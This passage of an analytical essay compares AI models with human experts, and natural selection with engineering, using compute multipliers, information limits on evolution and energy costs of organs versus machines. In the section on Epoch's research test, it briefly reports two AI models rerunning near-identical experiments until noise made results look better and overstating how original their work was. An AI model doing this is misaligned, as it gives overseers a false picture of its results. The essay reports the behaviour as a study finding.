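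The multiplier also depends on the choice of tasks. For Opus 5.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of this uncertainty to which tasks they happened to include, because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. They are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

In a separate experiment on four tasks, two models worked without seeing the scoring method. This roughly halved both multipliers, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the models might have compared better with experts working under the same conditions.

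Even this modest measure works only when the agents are fairly close in ability. If a model never reaches the score of the expert's first submission, its multiplier is the same however bad its work is. If a model beats the expert's best score, its multiplier depends only on how long it took to reach that score, and any further improvement doesn't count.

To cover a wider range, Jaffe and Sherburn link three references in a chain: the old model GPT-4, the human experts and Opus 5.0. They estimate the ratio between neighbouring references from models that are close enough to both. This gives GPT-4 a multiplier of 0.03 relative to the experts. But the method assumes that the ratio between two references stays the same at every score, and the ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks. Comparing people with a superintelligence in this way might take many more links, each adding uncertainty.

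Chains may still work well for agents of similar kinds. On *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier rises fairly regularly with Epoch's index of general capability, although it has risen much faster since December 2025. This supports using one rough scale for AI models that companies build in similar ways, but it is not evidence that the same scale would suit natural selection.

### When the weaker agent never gets there

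Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, but no internet access, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed down training, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until random variation made their results look better, and both exaggerated the originality of their work.

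Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several bad results. Owen and Bye infer that AI models still have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

These results do not contradict *TasteVal*, because Epoch didn't test Opus 5.5. Both studies tested Sol. Its final scores on *TasteVal* were 92% of the experts', but it achieved only 15% of the human improvement in Epoch's test. Part of the difference comes from the baselines. *TasteVal* measures progress from a deliberately weak solution, whereas Epoch measured it from a strong one, in which the easy improvements had already been made.

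Epoch also compared the models with a human invention that it chose after the invention had succeeded. Many researchers presumably tried to improve AI training at about the same time and found nothing worth publishing. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might have failed too. Because the test covers only one invention, it provides little evidence of how often models would match human inventions in general.

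Other evidence also suggests that models are much better at improving things than at inventing them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions that agents produced for AI research problems and judged only three novel.

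*TasteVal* did not find any inventions either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, of which 72% combined published methods and 20% adjusted a standard one. Any advantage the experts had at inventing did not show up in these tasks, where combining known methods was enough.

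We cannot calculate the ratio of resources that models and humans would need to reach the same result in Epoch's test, because the models never matched the human result and nobody knows how much more chip time they would have needed. We also cannot calculate this ratio for natural selection and engineers making a butterfly, because people cannot yet build one with any amount of resources. But both have produced things that fly and things that store energy, and for tasks like these we can at least compare what each uses to achieve the same performance.

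## How much design information natural selection can accumulate

Biologists have tried to use the share of offspring that die without breeding to estimate how much improvement animal genomes have kept. We can't work this out from the number of animals that selection has tested.

### One bit per generation

Suppose each pair of animals has four offspring. If the population is steady, two of the four breed, so at best selection keeps the better half. Halving the possibilities gives one bit of information. For example, if half the offspring carry a good version of a gene, half carry a bad one, and only those with the good version breed, the bad version disappears in one generation.

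Now suppose ten genes each have a good and a bad version, equally common. Only one offspring in 1,024 inherits all ten good versions. To breed only from such offspring and still keep up its numbers, the population would need 2,048 offspring per pair. In general, if each pair has $N$ offspring, the most that selection can supply in this simple model is

$$\log_2\frac{N}{2} \text{ bits per generation}$$

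If two of a couple's four offspring survive to reproduce, selection adds at most one bit of information per generation. If two of sixteen survive, it adds at most three. The actual figure is lower, because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. For example, lightning kills zebras regardless of their genes, so those deaths add no information.

Robert Worden, a theorist at University College London, estimates that animals have gone through roughly 100 million generations in the past half-billion years. If selection adds one bit per generation, that comes to 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The human genome holds 750 megabytes at two bits per letter, so on this reckoning selection has had time to fill about a sixtieth of it.

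The same calculation gives an absurd answer for bacteria. At one generation a day, a line of bacteria would go through about a trillion generations in 3 billion years, but the genome of *E. coli* can hold only about 9 million bits. Something other than a shortage of generations must therefore limit the information in bacteria. A full account must also include how genomes lose information.

### Kimura's estimate

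The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first well-known calculation of how much information natural selection can accumulate, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability that something would occur by chance, which is the same formula as for optimisation power. He related it to the *substitutional load*, the amount by which a population's average fitness falls short while a better gene variant replaces an older one.

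The relation is easy to derive for organisms with one copy of each gene. Suppose a variant starts at frequency $p_0$ and its carriers multiply faster than the others by $s$. When its frequency is $p$, the population's average growth rate is $s(1-p)$ below that of the carriers, and $p$ rises at a rate of $sp(1-p)$. The shortfall, added up until the variant is universal, is

$$\int s(1-p)\,dt = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = \ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

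A random member of the original population would have had the variant with probability $p_0$, so its spread is worth $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits. Dividing the bits by the load gives Kimura's formula for the information gained per generation, $H$, from the load per generation, $L_e$:

$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L_e$$

The advantage $s$ has dropped out. Stronger selection costs more in each generation but finishes sooner.

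Kimura put $L_e$ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals had accumulated something like $10^8$ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago (145 million bits, at one generation a year). He thought this information accounted for the improved organisation of higher animals compared with their Cambrian ancestors.

The formula is more secure than the value of 0.199 used for the load. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, derived that value from a hypothesis that mutation rates and the dominance of harmful genes evolve to minimise the total load. He assumed that evolution at its standard rate replaces one gene every 300 generations, and took the damage done by harmful mutations from a study of marriages between relatives. The hypothesis then predicted mutation rates fairly close to those of fruit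 flies, which gives it some support but falls well short of showing that the same load applied to trilobites and horses. Kimura also noted that his total for accumulated information lay within an earlier estimate of the information in a human body, but that estimate ran from $10^7$ to $10^9$ bits, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Worden's speed limit

Kimura counted changes in genes, whereas Worden, in a 1995 paper, counted only what shows in an organism's body and behaviour. He restated the argument in a postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members becomes entirely blue-eyed, it gains one bit. It gains another if the range of its members' weights narrows from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg. The measure applies to a species, not an individual, and it gives only differences in information, not a total, because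 one can always include more traits.

Worden's limit is the $\log_2(N/2)$ of the simple model. All traits share it, so a bit used for the immune system isn't available for the legs. Worden argues that the limit still holds with sexual reproduction and partly isolated populations, though he accepts that the mathematics is not rigorous. The limit is a long-run average, so it can be exceeded for short periods. For example, if moles lost their eyes through one genetic switch but kept the genes for making them, their descendants might recover whole eyes within a few generations.

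Worden expects real rates to be far lower. He imagines a new organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises the number of offspring by 20%. About one animal in a trillion would have it by chance, so it has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each raising the number of offspring by 2%. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the new feature, and it takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is 0.03 bits per generation.

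This assumes that the stages spread one after another. If each were useful without the others, all ten could spread during the same 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher. The example therefore applies to organs whose parts depend on each other, rather than to evolution in general.

Worden also uses the speed limit to estimate how much is new in the human brain. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to brains, 100 million generations would supply 10 million bits. Most of the human brain's growth happened in the past 2 million years, which Worden equates with 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each it would be 80,000. Even a whole bit per generation would then have added only 80,000 bits, less than 1% of the total. This still supports his conclusion that the human brain is mostly a larger version of a design that other primates share, but the argument depends on the speed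 limit being correct.

### What sex adds

The physicist David MacKay argued in a 1999 preprint and a 2003 textbook that sexual populations can gain far more than one bit of information per generation. In his model, a genome has $G$ positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. It gains up to about one bit per generation if it reproduces asexually, and on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits if it reproduces sexually.

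The square root comes from the spread of fitness. In random genomes, the number of good positions averages $G/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so removing the worse half raises the average by about $0.4\sqrt{G}$. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is a gain of about 4,000 good positions in one generation. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genomes together and restores most of the spread, so removing the worse half of the next generation raises the average by nearly as much. Without sex, descendants of the best few genomes soon take over, leaving little variation for selection to act on until new mutations arise.

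A good position isn't necessarily a bit of information, though. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), one reader complained that by MacKay's reckoning a randomly filled 100-megabyte hard drive holds 50 megabytes of useful information, because half of it is right by luck. Another replied that MacKay calculates information from frequencies in the population, so a population of random drives would score zero. If the good version of a position has frequency $f$, and luck alone would make it a half, then the position holds

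$$1 + f\log_2 f + (1-f)\log_2(1-f) \text{ bits}$$

In MacKay's model, if a genome has 10,000 positions, the first cull raises the average number of good positions from 5,000 to about 5,040, which amounts to less than half a bit of information. Ten such gains bring the average to 5,400, or 46 bits in total. Getting every position right amounts to 10,000 bits, and the population comes close to that within a few hundred generations, at an average of tens of bits per generation.

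This may explain why the argument has seemed paradoxical. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he couldn't see how killing half of a well-mixed population could add more than one bit to its gene frequencies. He is right about the first cull, but later culls add much more, because raising the share of good genes from 54% to 55% adds about nine times as much information as raising it from 50% to 51%.

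*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) draws the same contrast between growth with the square root of the number of genes and growth of one unit per generation. But Worden calls MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd. Switching a protein's letters one at a time from bad to good cannot improve it, because its shape depends on all of them together. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so Worden thinks fitness must at least be a product of many terms, not a sum.

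Multiplying the effects of genes instead of adding them does not by itself restore the speed limit. When the fitter half breeds, only the ranking matters, and ranking animals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The difficulty arises when one of the factors is zero, as when a broken enzyme kills an animal that is excellent in every other way. MacKay's assumption that effects add is poor for enzymes and eyes but much better for traits that many genes each affect slightly, which studies of whole genomes find are common.

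Worden also says that MacKay's rate would let a 40-bit organ evolve in a single generation. That doesn't follow, since the gain consists of tiny shifts scattered over the entire genome, not forty particular changes in one place. A better reason to doubt the rate is that MacKay's model assumes perfect culling, in which no fit animal ever dies by accident.

### A bound for finite populations

The dispute is partly about what to count as information. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) compares the probability distribution of evolutionary outcomes under selection with the distribution without it. The paper defines information, $D$, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures in bits how far selection has shifted the probabilities.

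The baseline keeps mutation and luck and removes only differences in reproductive success. If evolution were rerun many times in identical conditions, a position in the genome that selection made the same in every run would carry two bits, and one that came out at random would carry none. The information can be measured in bodies, genomes or whole populations. Bodies can't contain more of it than genomes, and genomes can't contain more than populations, so a limit for populations covers all three.

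Hledík and colleagues prove such a limit for each generation:

$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle, \qquad C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

Here $N$ is the population size, and $k$ is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 when selection acts on both parents. $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$, and $w_g$ is that genotype's number of offspring relative to the average. $C$ is the cost of selection, and the angle brackets denote its expected value. If half the animals leave no offspring and the other half leave twice the average, $C$ is 1.

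The earlier limits roughly equated the gain with the cost, whereas this one is larger by a factor of $N$. A single new mutation in a population of 100 shows how both can be right. Without selection, the mutation has a 1% chance of reaching fixation. If only the carrier is allowed to breed, fixation is certain, and selection gains $\log_2(100)$, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, which matches the earlier limits. If selection instead raises the chance only slightly above 1%, it gains a minute fraction of a bit, but up to 100 times as much information per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because most of its cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which adds no information to the final genome.

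The four results can all be applied to a population of 10,000 sexually reproducing animals with 100 million positions in the genome. Each pair has four offspring, and the better half of the offspring breed.

| Result | What it counts | Most per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | Improbability of the variants that spread | 1 bit |
| Worden | Narrowing of visible traits | 1 bit |
| MacKay | Good positions in the genome | About 4,000 positions (first cull) |
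| Hledík and colleagues | Departure from evolution without selection | 20,000 bits |

The last figure is an upper limit, and a population approaches it only if selection on each gene is weak. Hledík and colleagues give a milder example, with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, so a million generations could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier adaptations.

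### Keeping what selection has gained

Copying errors steadily erase genetic information, so selection has to keep removing them just to preserve what has already accumulated. In 2007, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information a genome could maintain despite this loss. He started from a rule that biologists paraphrase as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 animals before it kills one, so protecting a slightly useful letter of DNA takes as many deaths as protecting a vital one. In mammals, selection can provide about one bit of information per generation, and copying introduces about one error per 100 million letters. He concluded that selection could protect about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

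Selection would then have reached the limit within about 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms. For the last 600 million years, it would have been replacing old adaptations with new ones without increasing the total design information.

Yudkowsky tested the argument with a simulation, but the results did not match it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could sustain rose with the inverse *square* of the mutation rate. According to a summary of the discussion on LessWrong, the probable flaw is that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death.

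Suppose animals carry 100 harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The worse half carry about 108 and the better half about 92. If only the better half breed, the average falls by eight in one generation, so the population can absorb eight new mutations per animal. With 10,000 mutations each, it could absorb about 80. In a genome with $G$ meaningful positions and an error rate of $\mu$ per position, about $\mu G$ new errors arise in each generation, and selection can remove on the order of $\sqrt{G}$. These balance when

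$$\mu G \approx \sqrt{G}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G \approx \frac{1}{\mu^2}$$

With an error rate of one in 100 million, that is $10^{16}$ positions, more than a million times the size of the human genome. Like MacKay's rate, this figure holds only with random mating and perfect culling.

Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the idea, taken from the biologist George Williams, that there is a limit to how much information natural selection can accumulate. He pointed out that the human genome has only about 25,000 protein-coding genes, and that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

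For finite populations, Hledík and colleagues found two rates at which selection can maintain information. Per unit of cost, a population can hold about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\mu} \text{ bits under strong selection, and } \frac{N}{\mu(1+4N\mu)} \text{ bits under weak selection}$$

Yudkowsky's bound of 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits, would be about the right size if every letter were under strong selection. At his error rate, the limit would then be about 70 million bits, roughly a third of his figure. If selection on each letter is weak, the limit at the same error rate is about a trillion bits for a population of 10,000, so his bound is about 5,000 times too low.

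Hledík and colleagues simulated weak selection on 40 organisms with 1,000 positions each. Each position was in its good state only about two-thirds of the time and held less than a tenth of a bit of information. Together, the 1,000 positions held 88 bits, with a cost of selection of only 0.0012 per generation. Populations that did not recombine held less information, and recombination helped less when selection was strong, because genes then began to interfere with one another.

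So mutation need not stop a genome from filling up, but this does not show that the human genome is full. Biologists can detect selection on fewer than 15% of its letters. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives what it calls a naive estimate of at least 7% of 700 megabytes, or 49 megabytes. That is nearly twice Yudkowsky's ceiling and about four times Kimura's total. The "at least" is questionable, because different sequences often do the same job, so a letter under selection may well carry less than two bits. On the other hand, letters under selection too weak to detect could together hold a good deal of information. Nobody has measured the human total, but tens of megabytes is a reasonable guess.

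The environment may also limit how much information a species can accumulate, independently of mutation. Krakauer argues that organisms can't become more complex than the environment that selects them. If so, a species in a simple, unchanging environment would eventually stop gaining information, however many generations it had.

### The computation that evolution performed

AI forecasters have instead estimated how much computation evolution has performed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI capable of transforming the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that one of her six reference points, the *evolution anchor*, assumes that training would take as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about $10^{16}$ seconds, or 300 million years, by about $10^{25}$ arithmetic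 operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at once, to get $10^{41}$ operations. She gave this anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast and regarded it as an upper limit, with the real requirement probably many orders of magnitude lower.

One objection is that the count includes brains but not the world around them. A gazelle's brain did not have to compute the lion, the grass or the weather, which the physical world supplied. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate enough of that world to make the tests meaningful. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* therefore doubts that $10^{41}$ is really an upper limit. AI developers can train models on stored text or simple video games, which take little compute to supply, but a savannah is much harder to simulate.

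*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects this and other criticisms, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it. One is that the estimate leaves out the search over ways of building a brain, and including it would raise the total. Another is that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, so a designer with better methods would need less computation. The report also estimates how much computation the sunlight received by the Earth could have powered.

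A rough version of that calculation shows how wide the range is. The Earth intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at ordinary temperatures. Over Cotra's $10^{16}$ seconds, that sunlight could have powered about $6 \times 10^{53}$ erasures, trillions of times her total. Life has been far less efficient than that, so the report proposes less extreme conversions.

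Luck is a further problem because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves anywhere else. If the same search took place on a million similar planets and failed on 999,999 of them, the computation performed on the successful one would greatly understate the expected computation needed for a success. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they thought that computers would need more than another century of Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, to match even the search on Earth.

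### Search, storage and performance

Dividing Cotra's $10^{41}$ operations by Kimura's $10^8$ bits gives $10^{33}$ operations per bit. The two numbers describe different things, and neither measures how good the resulting animals are, so their ratio does not measure how wasteful selection is.

A combination lock with four ten-digit dials illustrates the difference. It has 10,000 settings, so specifying the right one takes 13.3 bits. A thief who tries settings in random order needs about 5,000 attempts on average, while one who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40. Both learn the same 13.3 bits, and the value of that information depends on whether the lock is on a bank vault or an empty shed.

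In living things, the amount of search, the information stored and the resulting performance can also change independently. Most of the computation in Cotra's estimate was used for finding food and avoiding predators, and each life provides selection with little more information than how many offspring the animal left. Search can also continue for a very long time without adding information. Yudkowsky sees no reason to think that a dog is more complex than a dinosaur, although selection has continued to test animals since the dinosaurs. Performance can improve sharply without much new information, as it would if the moles' descendants regained their eyes.

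The amount of design information stored in a genome can mean two things. In a comment, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared the genome to a program in which most of the code appears at random or by copying, and the programmer can correct only $K$ bits. In one sense, the finished program contains $K$ bits of design. But far more than $K$ of its bits may do something useful, because the corrected bits work together with the random ones. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens in genomes. When a gene is duplicated and the copy drifts into a new role, the organism gains a long stretch of working DNA from very few bits of selection.

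### Whether human technology has a comparable count

Kimura, Worden, MacKay and Hledík and colleagues count information only in organisms, not in technology. *Information theory and FOOM*, an essay on whether AI progress could suddenly explode, discusses human knowledge alongside evolution, but it relies on assumed laws of growth. In one, people gain important knowledge at a rate set by the logarithm of all the information they have. The essay does not count the design information in cars, bridges or anything else.

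Their formulas do not apply to engineering unchanged, because a car design has no fixed number of offspring and engineers can combine features from any number of earlier designs. Hledík and colleagues' definition looks more promising because it needs only probabilities with and without selection. For genes, researchers can estimate the probabilities without selection by experiment. They have put random stretches of DNA into yeast and *E. coli* and measured how strongly each one switches on a gene. For cars, researchers would need to estimate what factories would have built if nobody had selected designs for whether they worked.

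Engineers leave a vast written record, but the size of a drawing or computer file, like the 750 megabytes of the human genome, measures storage space. It sets an upper limit on the design information but doesn't show how much of that space people have used for it.

We can very roughly compare how much search natural selection and human designers have done. If a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and 100 billion people have lived for 30 years each, then all human thought comes to about $10^{35}$ operations. That is a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution, and only a small part of it went into designing things. By this count, selection used at least a million times as much computation as human designers. This could mean that selection has achieved far more, or that it used far more computation for each achievement.

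## Organisms and machines compared on the same tasks

Kidneys and dialysis machines both clean blood, and leaves and solar panels both capture sunlight. For tasks like these, one can compare how much energy or material each side needs to get the same result. In about 2018, Paul Christiano made this comparison for seven tasks in an informal document.

He concluded that human engineers usually do worse than evolution, but by a surprisingly small and consistent margin. An artefact typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. In the table, the *payback period* is the time something takes to capture or store as much energy as went into making it.

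| Artefact | Counterpart | Measure | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Payback period | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Operations per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
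| V100 computer chip | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for the power used | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Animals | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra, in her forecast for Open Philanthropy, had to decide whether an AI would need more computation than a brain to do the same work. Partly because of the comparisons in the table, she assumed it would need ten times as much, or about $10^{16}$ operations per second.

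### A kidney and a dialysis machine

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, or 6% of the time, so it averages about 170 watts. Christiano did not know how much power kidneys use, but they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and the body runs on about 80 watts, so he guessed 0.5 watts. By that estimate, the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, rounded to 3 in the table.

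Mass is a poor guide to energy use, so the calculation underestimates what the kidneys use, although its arithmetic is right. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses a fifth of its energy. Kidneys also use a lot of energy for their size because they constantly pump salts back into the blood, and physiologists usually attribute 6 to 10% of the body's resting energy use to them. That is 5 to 8 watts, so the dialysis machine uses only about 20 to 35 times as much. The comparison still somewhat favours the machine, which filters blood part-time, whereas kidneys work continuously and also release hormones.

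For manufacturing, Christiano took a $15,000 dialysis machine that serves 15 patients, or $1,000 per patient. He converted this to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A 150-gram kidney contains roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, so by this measure the machine takes about 100,000 times as much energy per patient. He lowered this ratio to about 10,000 because the dialysis industry has a reputation for inefficiency.

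### Hearts, livers and eyes

Other rows do not quite match the calculations behind them. A heart uses about 2.5 watts, and Christiano thought that an artificial one draws "much less than 50 watts". If so, the artificial heart uses well under 20 times as much power, although the table allows for a factor of 100.

For energy storage, Christiano compared the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with a plant that turns electricity into liquefied methane. At his exchange rate, the plant would have to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, while the liver needs about 12. The gap is a factor of about 1,700, but his table gives 100. He thought the comparison was unfair to engineers because electricity is more directly useful than sugar, which may be why he chose the smaller figure.

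The eye is the hardest to compare because it does several things at once. The best all-round sensor Christiano found, made by Atmel in 2003, used about 10 times the eye's power, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these differences puts the eye ahead by a factor of 10,000. He thought this overstated the eye's advantage, because its sharpest vision covers only the centre of its view, and his best guess was a factor of about 1,000.

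Some of that gap has since closed. Burden, Libby and colleagues report in *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024) that the latest phone cameras have about as many pixels as a human eye has light-sensitive cells. The best artificial sensors can detect single photons, as biological ones can.

Christiano also made an error in estimating the cost of cameras, converting $15 into 600 kilowatt-hours instead of 300. This factor of two hardly matters because he put the gap at a factor of a million.

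### A brain and a computer chip

Christiano credited the V100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, with 50 trillion operations per second for 300 watts. He put the brain at 1,000 trillion for 20 watts, so per watt the brain does

$$\frac{1000/20}{50/300} = 300 \text{ times as much}$$

He then cut this gap by a factor of about ten, to about 30, for three reasons. The V100 calculates with 16-bit numbers, and he thought 8 bits would suit the brain's operations better. The V100 also seems to move more data per operation than a brain does. And 1,000 trillion was a high estimate for the brain; he considered anything down to 100 trillion plausible.

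Nvidia's B200, which data centres were installing in large numbers in 2025, has a peak rate of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts. The V100's advertised peak was 125 trillion, so Christiano's figure assumed 40% of the peak. At the same percentage, the B200 would perform 900 trillion operations per second. That reduces the gap from a factor of 300 to about 56, or from 30 to about 6 with the same tenfold allowance.

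So on Christiano's assumptions, the gap in energy use is now less than one order of magnitude. Progress has been slower than he might have expected, though. He estimated that chips had improved tenfold every five years since 2000. At that rate, the gain over the roughly seven years between these two chips would have been 25-fold, but it was fivefold.

The brain's computing speed is far less certain than the chip's. According to Astral Codex Ten, Open Philanthropy's Joe Carlsmith concluded that the brain probably performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. Depending on where in that range the true figure lies, the B200 does anywhere from nearly twice as much computation per watt as a brain to about 1/5,600 as much.

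Manufacturing costs have changed less. Christiano estimated that a brain contains about 2 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy. Matching a brain would take 20 V100s, which cost $60,000 at $3,000 each. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is equivalent to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 600,000 times the energy in the brain. He adjusted this ratio down to about 100,000 in his text, but his table gives 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a chip of the B200's generation at $30,000 to $40,000. If making the chip costs a third of its price, the chips needed to match a brain cost about $13,000, and the unadjusted ratio is still about 130,000.

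### The weight and price of a solar panel

Christiano also compared the weights of panels and leaves. A rooftop panel weighs about 40 pounds (18 kilograms), and he took its area as 10 square metres. But the panel he described has 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, and these cover only

$$60 \times 0.156^2 \approx 1.5 \text{ square metres}$$

The panel therefore weighs about 12 kilograms per square metre, not 1.8. Christiano estimated that rice leaves weigh 20 to 50 grams per square metre, so the panel is 250 to 600 times as heavy as the leaves, not 50 times.

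Botanists normally dry leaves before weighing them, however, and about three-quarters of a living leaf is water. A living rice leaf weighs more like 80 to 200 grams per square metre, so the panel is only 60 to 155 times as heavy. This is, by coincidence, not far from Christiano's original figure.

Confusing dried and fresh leaves caused a larger error in Christiano's estimate of manufacturing cost. He assumed that 10 square metres of leaves weigh 40 grams and contain as much energy per gram as fresh spinach, which gives 0.01 kilowatt-hours. At a dry weight of 20 to 50 grams per square metre, the leaves would weigh 200 to 500 grams. Dry plant matter contains about 4 kilocalories per gram, so they would contain about 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours. Ten square metres of panels cost $2,000, equivalent to 40,000 kilowatt-hours. The panels therefore cost about 20,000 to 40,000 times as much as the leaves,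 compared with Christiano's estimate of a million times.

His figure implied that a leaf captures as much energy as it took to make in about a minute, which puzzled him because the fastest-growing water plants take half a day to double in size. The correction also makes the estimate fit the growth of real plants much better. If leaves store 4% of the energy in full sunlight, 10 square metres store energy at about 400 watts and take a few hours to store 1 to 2 kilowatt-hours.

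Neither mistake affects the payback row of the table, which Christiano calculated from prices. Large solar plants cost about $1 per watt in 2018, which he converted into 20 kilowatt-hours. With five hours of full sun a day, each watt of panel capacity takes 4,000 days, or 11 years, to produce that much energy, 8,000 times as long as the half-day for water plants. The International Renewable Energy Agency's 2025 report on costs gives a world average of about $0.69 per watt for large plants completed in 2024. At that price, the ratio is still about 5,500.

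### What the exchange rate hides

Most of the 11 years comes from treating money as energy. The price of a solar power station includes wages, land, interest and profit, none of which has an equivalent in the calories of a leaf. Researchers who add up the energy used to make and install panels usually find that the panels repay it in about a year. On that basis, a panel takes about 700 times as long as the water plant, rather than 5,500 times.

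Christiano accepted that his exchange rate might make evolution look up to ten times better than it is. He also counted only the chemical energy in a finished organ, not the energy the body used to grow it. He thought this understated the total energy by less than a factor of ten, since predators are said to recover about 10% of the energy their prey consumed. Both simplifications favour the organism, and together they could account for nearly two of the four or five orders of magnitude in his manufacturing gaps.

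The weight of a solar panel depends heavily on what people want from it. A roof can support glass and an aluminium frame, so most buyers care little about their weight. The Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar aircraft made by Airbus, uses much lighter cells. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), they produce more than 350 watts per square metre and more than 1,500 watts per kilogram. The cells therefore weigh about 0.23 kilograms per square metre, slightly more than a living leaf of the same area, and they capture much more energy.

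### Photosynthesis and solar cells, step for step

Christiano lists solar panels as ten times as efficient as plants in his table, but describes them in his text as only "a little bit more efficient". Either can be right, depending on whether the comparison includes energy storage. Electricity from a panel must be used at once or stored, whereas a plant already stores energy in its sugar, wood and seeds.

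*Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) compares photosynthesis with solar panels whose electricity splits water into oxygen and hydrogen, a fuel that can be stored and burned. This is a good match for photosynthesis because splitting water takes almost the same energy per electron (1.23 electronvolts) as making carbohydrate (1.24).

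A silicon panel of the time converted about 18% of strong sunlight into electricity. Over a whole year, with the sun often low in the sky, it averaged about 95% of that. The equipment that splits the water was about 80% efficient, so the total is

$$0.18 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 14\%$$

The panels' voltage does not exactly match what the equipment needs, which wastes another 20 to 30% and leaves 10 to 11%. Crops typically store no more than 1% of the year's sunlight in harvestable plant matter, so the panels are about ten times as efficient.

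Much of the difference comes from the seasons, since a field stores no energy in the months when nothing is growing. During rapid growth, the highest efficiencies are 3.5% for plants with the common form of photosynthesis, such as rice, and 4.3% for plants such as maize that concentrate carbon dioxide in their leaves. The panels are only two to three times as efficient as these plants. Microalgae in tanks do better than crops, at about 3% over a year and perhaps 5 to 7% for short periods.

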